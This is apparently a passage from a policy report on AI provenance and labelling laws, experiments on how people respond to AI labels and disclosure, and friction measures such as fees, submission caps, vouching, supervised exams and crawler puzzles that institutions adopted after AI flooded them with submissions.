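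VerifiedHuman, a certification scheme founded in 2023, covers writing, music, visual art and other fields. Its members voluntarily commit to standards based on a five-level scale of AI involvement. The scheme relies on their word and does not scan their work for signs of AI. The organisation compares its label to Fair Trade coffee, although Fair Trade also uses inspectors who visit farms and examine accounts.

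Such a promise is informative only if authors stand to lose enough by lying. By the earlier formula, their expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. When nobody can recognise AI text, the chance of exposure is low, though a leaked chat history or a former assistant can still expose an author. The penalty could be the end of a well-known novelist's career, but somebody who sells 200 e-books under invented names could drop one name and choose another. The mark is therefore most credible from authors with a reputation to lose, and it helps unknown writers least.

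Signed identities could make it harder for people to go back on their promises. The Creator Assertions Working Group's method lets a named person sign a statement about their relationship to a work, and that person cannot plausibly deny the signature later. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, but a publisher who discovers a lie has clear evidence of who told it.

### California's provenance law

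California has made some provenance records compulsory. The legislature passed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in 2024 and extended it to platforms, cameras and model-hosting sites in 2025 through AB 853. Two more laws, SB 1000 and AB 2713, amended the rules on 30 September 2026. The table combines the text of all three amending laws, as published by the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 853*, 2025; SB 1000, 2026; AB 2713, 2026).

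| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |
| Sites that host downloadable AI models | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required mark | 1 January 2027 |
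| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Add a hidden record by default, and give users a choice about including it | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that date |

The provider's mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time, and show whether the system created or altered the content. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed both an exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users and a duty to offer users a visible label. The checking tool generally may not reveal personal information without the person's consent, and platforms do not have to keep or display such information.

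Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that compliance was patchy about two weeks after the providers' duties began.

As with the EU's marking rules, officials can enforce much of this without being able to recognise AI content. They can test a platform by uploading a marked file and seeing what happens to it, much as Indicator did. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored the rules for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is little for a company with billions of users.

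Enforcement is harder once someone has changed a model. A provider that knows a licensee has disabled the mark has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers do not have to monitor licensees, and the state will rarely learn about a modified copy on somebody's own computer.

The platform rules cover only data that follows or is compatible with widely adopted specifications from a standards body. C2PA data should qualify. The field that Meta AI uses probably qualifies too, so LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube may soon have to read it. Apple's own format may fall outside the rules unless Apple makes it compatible with such a specification.

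None of these marking duties applies to text. They will also take years to cover most photographs, because people can keep using cameras and phones made before 2028.

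## Experiments on how people respond to labels and disclosure

As marking rules take effect, people will see more AI labels and provenance records and may draw the wrong conclusions from them. Researchers test for this by showing people the same posts with and without a label and comparing their answers.

### AI labels on true stories

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, half of them true. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the full articles. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, and the drop was about as large for true headlines as for false ones. A "False" label lowered ratings by 9.33 points. Participants therefore didn't treat "AI-generated" as meaning false, but the label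 still made them believe true headlines somewhat less.

When the researchers wrongly put the AI label on headlines written by people, perceived accuracy fell by 2.11 points and willingness to share fell by 3.61. Mislabeling a reporter's work thus reduces readers' belief in it and willingness to share it about as much as if the reporter had used a model.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, explained the label to some participants. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label significantly lowered ratings only in the third group and among people who got no explanation. Readers apparently assume AI did all the work unless told otherwise.

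A platform could avoid much of the penalty by stating what the AI did, but it would usually have to rely on the author's account. If nobody can tell AI text from human text, an author who had a model write the whole article can say that the model only tidied the prose.

Labels on images can also mislead people about the accompanying text. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts that paired a true or false claim with a real or AI-generated image. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, raising accuracy on these posts from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with real images.

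Overall, labels led participants to make roughly one more mistake per 100 posts when telling true claims from false ones. The harm to judgments about real photographs matters because people can deceive without AI. For example, someone can caption an old picture of a flood with a new date, and a correct labelling system will leave it unlabelled because the photograph is real.

### Wording, medium and the question asked

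Labels reduced belief in some experiments but not in others. In *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, labels convinced people that AI had made a picture but did not change how true they thought it was. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants in which labels reduced belief in political posts, even when the claims were true.

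The difference may arise because some pictures are evidence for a post's claim and others are only decoration. If a post says that a boxer waved a flag in the ring, the picture is the evidence, and learning that AI made it is a good reason to doubt the claim. An AI label on a decorative image of a coin has no bearing on whether a post about a new tax is true. Average effects will depend on how many posts of each kind the researchers chose.

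Labels have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages that were labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The experiment involved over 1,500 Americans, according to Hedrih's *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (2026). The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average regardless of the label, even though most participants believed the labels.

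*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment, found that an AI label made a policy article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but they usually have to trust the source of a factual report. A law that requires labels on AI-written campaign messages may therefore inform voters without making the messages less persuasive.

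In some studies, a label's effect on belief depends on its wording. In an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Both effects are fairly small compared with how widely people's answers vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, compares these results with its own German experiment, in which "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had nearly the same effect, about 0.27 standard deviations.

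More detailed labels don't seem to discourage people. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), participants found them clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with the images just as much. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the outlet said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money. They still trusted the outlet less than if it had used photographs.

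The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the opposite for false claims with AI images. Some readers may think of AI as impartial on scientific questions, but one experiment is weak evidence for that.

### What people infer from a missing label

When a platform labels some items, people may also judge the rest differently. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this with fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines, and for some participants they marked half of the false ones as disputed. People who saw no warnings rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who saw warnings, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with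 a warning and 0.229 for false headlines without one.

A perfectly rational reader would also place more trust in headlines without a flag. Suppose half of all headlines are false, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and flag every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, 25 get a flag, and 50 of the remaining 75 are true. A headline without a flag is now 67% likely to be true, up from 50%. The added trust is justified for the unflagged headlines as a group, but it also extends to the 25 false ones that nobody checked.

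The effects on sharing were larger. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people who sometimes share political content which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were labeled, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

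At that level of coverage, the stamps still reduced average sharing of false headlines, to about 21%. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same at lower coverage, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase average sharing. But the increase in sharing of unstamped headlines would probably shrink, since readers who know that fact-checkers reach few headlines have less reason to trust an unstamped one.

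AI labels can have a similar side effect, making people more likely to believe images without a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and asked whether each pictured event had taken place. Two groups saw labels on half of the AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief fell by about 0.09 for labelled images and rose by 0.019 for unlabelled ones. The rise was clearest for real photographs, at 0.024, while the rise of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

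Taken at face value, these figures suggest that labelling only a small share of AI images does almost nothing to reduce belief in them. If a platform labelled 14% of AI images, as Instagram did in Indicator's 2026 audit, average belief would fall by only about 0.003 on the same scale.

Other experiments disagree about whether the side effect exists.

| Experiment | What people judged | Effect on unlabelled items |
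|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues | Accuracy of headlines, with fact-check warnings on others | Seemed slightly more accurate |
| Altay and Gilardi | Accuracy and sharing of headlines, with AI labels on others | No significant change |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether a pictured event took place | Slightly more believed |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Authenticity of images in political posts | Seemed more authentic |
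| *It Works When It Works* | Whether a person made a political image | Almost no change |

The medium may explain part of this. A missing AI label suggests that a person made the item, which is useful evidence that a photograph shows a real event but little evidence that a headline is accurate. In *It Works When It Works*, the small total effect combined two opposite effects. Unlabelled images gained credibility because others had labels, but seeing labels also made people more suspicious of images in general. The balance between these effects could easily vary with the images and the audience.

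Suspicion may depend on seeing a mixture of human and AI work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing both kinds. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result from Longoni and colleagues, who found that the penalty for labeling headlines as AI was 1.9 points when participants saw one kind of label and 3.63 when they saw both AI and human labels.

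Pennycook and colleagues removed the side effect by also stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "human-made" label might do the same for AI content. But a fact-checker can investigate whether a headline is true, whereas a human-made label often depends on the author's promise. If dishonest authors used the label freely, it would make their work more convincing.

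### The price of admitting AI use

People who disclose that they used AI also risk their own reputation. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this for several kinds of work and for people in different roles, including supervisors, subordinates and professors. In 13 experiments, more than 5,000 participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to the software vendor Datbot, investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%, although the work was the same.

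Disclosing AI use led to a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but the loss did not disappear. It occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose does not by itself protect honest people from it.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use. This gives people a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough. In the terms used earlier for penalties, disclosure is the better choice if

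p × E > D

where p is the chance of exposure, E is the trust lost through exposure and D is the trust lost through disclosure. Suppose a designer would lose 20 points of a client's trust by disclosing and 40 by being found out. Disclosure then pays only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the client can't recognise AI work and the chance is 5%, exposure would have to cost 400 points, which is more trust than anyone has to lose.

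As AI output improves, disclosure depends more on the maker's conscience or on evidence from outside the work. Partial labelling strengthens the temptation to conceal AI use, because a designer who conceals it avoids the penalty for disclosure and may also gain credibility when competitors disclose theirs.

A legal duty to disclose can add a fine for people caught hiding their AI use, but it does not by itself make them more likely to be caught. Institutions can also reduce what people lose by disclosing. For example, a journal might state that language editing with AI is acceptable and that reviewers will not see the disclosure until they have judged the paper. Authors would then risk less by telling the truth, and the journal would still have a record if a problem emerged later.

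A "False" label is a more direct way to stop people believing falsehoods than an AI label. It had over three times the effect in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. It also doesn't penalise honest AI users or require anyone to recognise AI output, but somebody has to check each claim, which takes far longer than checking a file for a mark.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Public awareness of convincing fakes can help people deny things they really did, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments on this effect with over 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a political scandal, and some also read a response in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

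The politician could create doubt by suggesting that nobody can know what is real any more, or rally supporters by blaming opponents for inventing the story. Both responses increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. In a further experiment, a fact-check could remove the gain in support.

These denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. The finding about video may no longer hold, because Schiff and colleagues first published it in 2023, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. Voters who now see AI video every day may find the same denial more plausible.

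A signed recording could make a denial less believable, but only if voters understand the signature and accept the organisation behind it. Reassuringly, false denials in the experiments did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

### Showing people the provenance record

A provenance record gives viewers more information than a label. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested whether that information helps people judge accuracy. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, one of the companies behind C2PA, and another worked at the BBC.

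In one experiment, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance records and then with them. The records helped most when they showed that someone had combined several pictures to deceive viewers. Agreement with the false claims in those posts fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

About half of the participants saw a feed with some incomplete or invalid records. Their agreement with the posts' claims changed as follows.

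| Record shown | Change when the claim was true | Change when the claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Complete records moved people slightly towards the truth in both cases. Invalid records reduced the credibility of true claims more than that of false ones, because viewers treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture. Only two posts had an incomplete record, so the exact figures partly depend on which posts the researchers chose. But among people who saw the same genuine news article, belief was 0.43 points lower when it had an incomplete record than when it did not.

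Honest photographers can also end up with faulty records, as Nikon's customers did. An interface could reduce the damage by showing "We can't confirm this picture's history" instead of a red warning, though Feng and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the icon or the name of the record.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway saw news previews. Some previews had only a small Content Credentials logo, while others gave the source, date, location and edits. The provenance records made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news outlet, but the experiment did not test whether they improved people's judgment.

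None of the images was AI-generated, so the experiment did not test whether participants could use a record to spot a fake. The researchers also invented some details they could not obtain and used the same placeholder text for the edits. This was reasonable for an experiment on trust, but it means partly fictional records made readers more trusting. A forged record that looks valid, like the one for the AI-generated pug, might do the same.

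The BBC's own research found less benefit. Its *Does provenance build trust?* reports that showing provenance information had a mostly neutral effect on trust, with some increases. The BBC also reported that 83% of 1,200 respondents trusted the media more after seeing its credentials, but these were people who chose to answer three questions. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* adds that records did little to increase trust in images that people already trusted more than moderately. A news outlet with a weak reputation may therefore gain more from displaying records than one with a strong reputation, whether or not its pictures deserve more trust.

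### Habits that form over years

These experiments mostly measure first reactions. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants typically finished in 10 minutes, and they kept relying on labels even in a group where some labels were wrong. Ten minutes is too short to show how people respond after labels have misled them several times. Someone who believes an unlabelled fake and is later embarrassed by it may stop being reassured by a missing label, but survey participants rarely discover their mistakes until the survey is over.

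Sharing in a survey also has no consequences, since no friend sees the post. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share also get more shares on Twitter, so survey answers are probably useful for comparing headlines. The answers are less reliable for estimating how much a label would change real sharing over a year.

Results may also become outdated quickly. The words "AI-generated" had about twice as large an effect in Pawelczyk and colleagues' April 2025 experiment as in Wittenberg and colleagues' December 2023 experiment. The countries and images also differed, so the larger effect doesn't prove that people became more suspicious over time.

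The penalty for disclosing AI use could fade as more people use AI at work, though University of Arizona researchers Schilke and Reimann say this is unclear. It might also fade if labels become so common that people stop noticing them. Either change would help people who disclose honestly, but a label that readers ignore would no longer warn them about a fake.

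## Before-and-after evidence on fees, caps and other friction

Many institutions relied on the effort of writing to keep submissions few and informative, much as costly-signalling models predict. Now that AI has removed most of that effort, some have added other obstacles or cut the rewards for submitting.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert studied internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they addressed the particular job. If a worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application, the proposal got no points for tailoring.

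Before ChatGPT, on jobs that paid $30 to $250, making a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth $15. Employers had good reason to care less, because a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted good work. Tailoring had once taken time, and workers who spent more time on a proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent.

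Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29. In Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI tool on the same site. Workers with access wrote better-tailored letters and heard back from employers more often, and the weakest writers improved most. Across the site, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%. Employers relied more on reviews of past work, which newcomers do not have.

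In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals carry no information, employers hired the ablest workers less often. Abler workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less when employers had little except price to judge them by. Reputation and other visible traits explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. The simulation describes an extreme case, since a good proposal was still worth $15 in 2024. It also does not measure the ability of the people employers hired that year.

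Recruiters might try to favour letters that people wrote themselves. *Labor market signals* found that recruiters who learned of language model use placed more value on high-quality human letters. That preference helps honest writers only if recruiters can tell which letters people wrote themselves.

### curl stops paying for bug reports

From 2019, the free software project curl paid people who reported security flaws in its data-transfer program, which runs on phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the results in *The pressure* and companion posts. The scheme found 87 real flaws for just over $100,000, and more than 15% of reports used to be correct. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as people submitted flaws that AI had invented. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to make things up.

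Reports dropped substantially at first. In March curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when the payments ended. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified real flaws. If a given period in 2025 brought 100 reports and five real flaws, the same period in 2026 would have brought 200 reports and about 30 real flaws. The project therefore had about six times as many flaws to fix, although it had far less nonsense to read.

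The end of payments probably did not cause the improvement. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become good at finding real flaws. It is also unclear whether payments had caused the original flood of reports, because other projects that paid for them, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase. The early drop is hard to interpret because curl changed platforms at the same time.

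The curl project closed its reporting channel for all of July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that one report came to his private address and that there were no emergencies. The maintainers rested and returned to other work. But closing a channel does not remove the flaws, and Stenberg expected some reports to have piled up for August.

By late October, about ten reports a day were arriving. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, curl had also cut how many code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that curl would handle less serious flaws in public so that more people could help, although this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit them. These are statements of intent. Curl received more than 50 reports in the first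 few weeks of public handling, so people kept reporting, but the count does not show whether the maintainers had less to do.

A ban on AI would have been much worse for curl than the flood of reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have excluded all the reports of real flaws.

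### arXiv's limits

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried several kinds of friction. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes the reason: AI had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. The rule saves arXiv's volunteer moderators some work by relying on reviewers elsewhere, who face the same flood.

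In January 2026 arXiv also made it harder for new authors to qualify to submit with just an institutional email address, so more of them need an endorsement from an established author. Submissions kept rising. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice the number two years earlier. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

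On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. It received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate was only about 1% higher than in September, which has one fewer day. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

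Total submissions can rise even when a cap restrains prolific submitters. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper each and 1,000 people submit ten each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person would remove 8,000. If co-authors submit half of those 8,000 instead, and the number of people submitting one paper grows by 15%, the total is 40,500. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

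The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to moderators' time, even though AI lets some researchers get results in days instead of months. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. A newcomer who misjudges what arXiv accepts can therefore use up a month's allowance without posting anything.

The cap at least applies to all authors, however they write. arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist. Authors who use AI can therefore avoid suspension by checking the references, though the cap still applies to them.

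### Grants and conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted a similar pair of rules, effective 25 September 2025. It accepts at most six applications per lead researcher per calendar year and refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. NIH said in its notice that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Officials can enforce the cap by counting each researcher's applications, but to enforce the AI rule they have to determine whether a person or AI wrote the text.

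The notice also said that relatively few researchers submit more than six applications a year. The cap can therefore stop extreme cases but cannot reduce the total number of applications much.

Large AI conferences have also capped submissions, some very loosely. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limited authors to 25 papers each for 2025. Submissions still rose by about 13%, from 11,532 to 13,008. When few authors reach a cap, it mostly affects the co-authors of those who do. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025), a mathematical analysis of such rules, points out that when a conference rejects a senior researcher's surplus papers, a junior co-author may lose their only submission.

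IJCAI, a general AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper for 2026 and promised to spend the money on supporting reviewers. Papers are exempt if none of their authors appears on another submission, so a student with one paper pays nothing unless a co-author has another. This design addresses the usual objection to flat fees, but the announcement only shows the organisers' intentions and gives no evidence of the fee's effects.

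### Vouching for contributors

Some open-source projects now check whether a trusted member has vouched for a contributor before they review the code. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system he built for his own project, Ghostty. It lets a project automatically close proposed changes from anyone who has not been vouched for. Projects can also share their lists of vouched contributors, so someone trusted in one project may not have to earn that trust again in another. Hashimoto said that the effort of understanding a program used to filter out many poor contributions, and that AI had removed this filter.

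He described Vouch as experimental, and its adoption does not show that code improved or that reviewers saved time. A fair test would also count the good contributors who gave up because they knew nobody who could vouch for them.

Vouching also works badly against patient attackers. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool, and became a maintainer. They then inserted a hidden back door, which an engineer discovered in 2024. AI could make this kind of attack easier by producing years of useful contributions for many invented people. Vouching would still stop the casual contributor who sends the same careless change to 50 projects in an afternoon.

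### Supervised and oral exams

Universities have a strong reason to supervise exams. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concern about 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI answers got higher marks than real students' answers.

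Institutions are moving exams back to supervised rooms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use in written exams, had risen by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley over two academic years. The accountancy body ACCA announced that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating. These reports show that practice changed, but not whether cheating fell or students learned more. Marina and colleagues recommend more writing in class, but they collect teachers' examples and don't measure outcomes either.

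An older experiment gives some support for oral exams. In *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or on paper. Those who answered aloud did better, and no group seemed to be at a disadvantage. A sample of 99 could easily miss a problem that affects only a few students, such as those who stammer.

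The main obstacle is the cost of examiners' time. Examining 300 students for 25 minutes each takes 125 hours. Panos Ipeirotis of New York University used an AI voice agent to examine 36 students for about $15 in total. Most survey respondents said the exam tested their understanding, but most also found it more stressful than a written one. Students who take such an exam at home can have another model suggest the answers, so even a cheap AI-run exam needs a supervised room.

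### Puzzles for web crawlers

AI companies and others copy web pages in bulk with programs called crawlers, whose traffic can overwhelm small sites. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like those Dwork and Naor proposed for email. The browser tries numbers until one produces a hash that starts with enough zeros.

In one early case, the software project GNOME installed Anubis, and only 3% of the 81,000 requests made over about two and a half hours passed its puzzle, which left the server with much less work to do. Not all of the other 97% necessarily came from crawlers, since some people block the scripts that the puzzle needs.

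The puzzle stopped crawlers mainly because their operators had not yet bothered to solve it. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in August 2025 that solving it took about 65,000 hashes, while an ordinary rented server could compute about two million a second. At that speed, one server could solve the puzzle for all 11,508 sites then using Anubis in about six minutes, and each solution lasted a week. The same month, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers had learned to solve it. Sites can set harder puzzles, but these delay a person with an old phone much more than a company with a data centre.

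### British employment tribunal fees

None of these cases shows reliably whom the friction kept out. British employment tribunals provide better evidence, although their fees had nothing to do with AI. The tribunals hear disputes about matters such as unpaid wages, dismissal and discrimination. Claims were free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees that came to £390 for simpler claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for others, such as unfair dismissal. The government wanted users to bear some of the cost and hoped to encourage settlements and deter weak claims.

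Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low. In 2014 the government also began requiring most claimants to contact a conciliation service first, but the sharp fall came earlier. The fees ended in July 2017, and in the last quarter of that year individuals brought 90% more claims than a year earlier. Claims fell when the fees began and rose when they ended, so the fees were very probably the main cause of the fall.

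Weak claims do not appear to have fallen more than strong ones. After the fees came in, a smaller share of claims succeeded and a larger share failed, the opposite of what the government had hoped. This evidence is imperfect because strong claims may settle before a tribunal decides them. But the Supreme Court noted that settlement through the conciliation service had also become slightly less common, perhaps because some employers waited to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

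Whether a worker would pay the fee depended on the size of the claim as well as its strength, so fees could deter a strong small claim but not a weak large one. Suppose a worker is owed £500 and has an 80% chance of winning. A 2013 government study found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award, so the worker has a 40% chance of getting back the £500 and the £390 fee. The expected return is £356, less than the fee. Another worker has a 15% chance of winning £20,000 for unfair dismissal. With the same risk of not being paid, the expected return is £1,590, more than the £1,200 fee.

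In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a case brought by a trade union, the Supreme Court struck down the fees as unlawful from the start because they effectively denied some people access to justice. Fee waivers existed, but savings of £3,000 could disqualify a household, and the Court described low-paid families who would have had to give up ordinary spending to pay. Even people who could afford the fee had no sensible reason to pay it for a small claim. The Court also found the higher fee indirectly discriminatory, partly because it put women at a disadvantage.

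The judges found that claims benefit people other than the claimant. Tribunal decisions clarify the law for everyone, and employers are more likely to respect workers' rights if they know that workers can enforce them. Bug reports also protect people other than the sender. A conference has more freedom to charge fees than a court, since nobody has a legal right to present a paper there, but it can still lose good work from people who cannot pay.

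### Who is shut out

Each kind of friction excludes different people. The table gives a rough comparison based on these cases.

| Friction | Poor applicants | Newcomers | Disabled people | People far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Severe without waivers | Severe if they expect to fail several times | Often severe, because many have low incomes | Exchange rates and payment systems add difficulty |
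| Computing time | Old devices are slow | Little effect | Scripts may conflict with assistive software | Little effect |
| Caps | Little effect | Failed attempts use up the allowance | Little effect | Little effect |
| Physical presence | Travel and lost wages | Little effect | Severe without adjustments | Severe |
| Vouching | Fewer useful contacts | Severe | Harder if contacts form at events they cannot attend | Harder if members know each other locally |

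Caps exclude the fewest kinds of people, but they can hurt those who need many attempts. A scientist whose salary depends on grants may have good reason to send NIH a seventh application. A job applicant who faces discrimination may need 100 applications to get as many interviews as someone else gets from 30.

Institutions can make exceptions for people who can't meet the usual requirements. A conference can waive its fee, a university can examine a disabled student at home with a human supervisor, and a software project can let strangers earn trust by fixing small problems. These exceptions take staff time and attract people who want to avoid the friction. If a waiver requires only a written account of hardship, an applicant can have a model write one. Asking for a benefits letter is safer, but it gives poor applicants more paperwork than others.

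Stenberg considered charging for bug reports but decided against it. International payments and refund disputes would have created more work, and a fee would have deterred some people who had found real flaws.

### When well-funded AI users simply pay

Critics of fees are right that a fee cannot limit a rich organisation that is willing to pay it. At IJCAI's price, 1,000 papers cost at most $100,000, which a large AI company would hardly notice. A fee high enough for the company to notice would exclude almost everyone else.

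How much this matters depends on what the institution needs. In November, Anthropic's free scanning programme for open-source projects gave curl 45 findings in one batch. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 14 November 2026 counted five as confirmed flaws so far and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. Anthropic could easily have paid a fee for each finding, and curl would have wanted them anyway, because a bug report is useful whoever pays for it, as long as somebody has time to check it.

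Fees can help with that if the institution spends them on checking. If a careful review costs $300 and the fee is $300, a company that submits 1,000 papers also pays for 1,000 reviews. If the fee is $100, the conference is $200,000 short. Even a fee that covers the full cost does not produce skilled reviewers quickly. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to fund more developers, but he wrote during the flood that it was a little late for help in the short term.

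An organisation can also charge more for each additional submission. If the first paper is free, the second costs $100 and the price doubles for each paper after that, ten papers cost $51,100 in total. The company will try to submit under many names, so steep prices need the same identity checks as a cap.

Fees are a much worse solution when the number of submissions affects the decision. If a government counts the responses to a public consultation, a $1 fee lets a company buy 100,000 apparent supporters for $100,000. Officials could instead limit each verified person to one response, or judge the arguments without counting responses, so that repeating an argument adds nothing.

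## The legal record on holding deployers accountable

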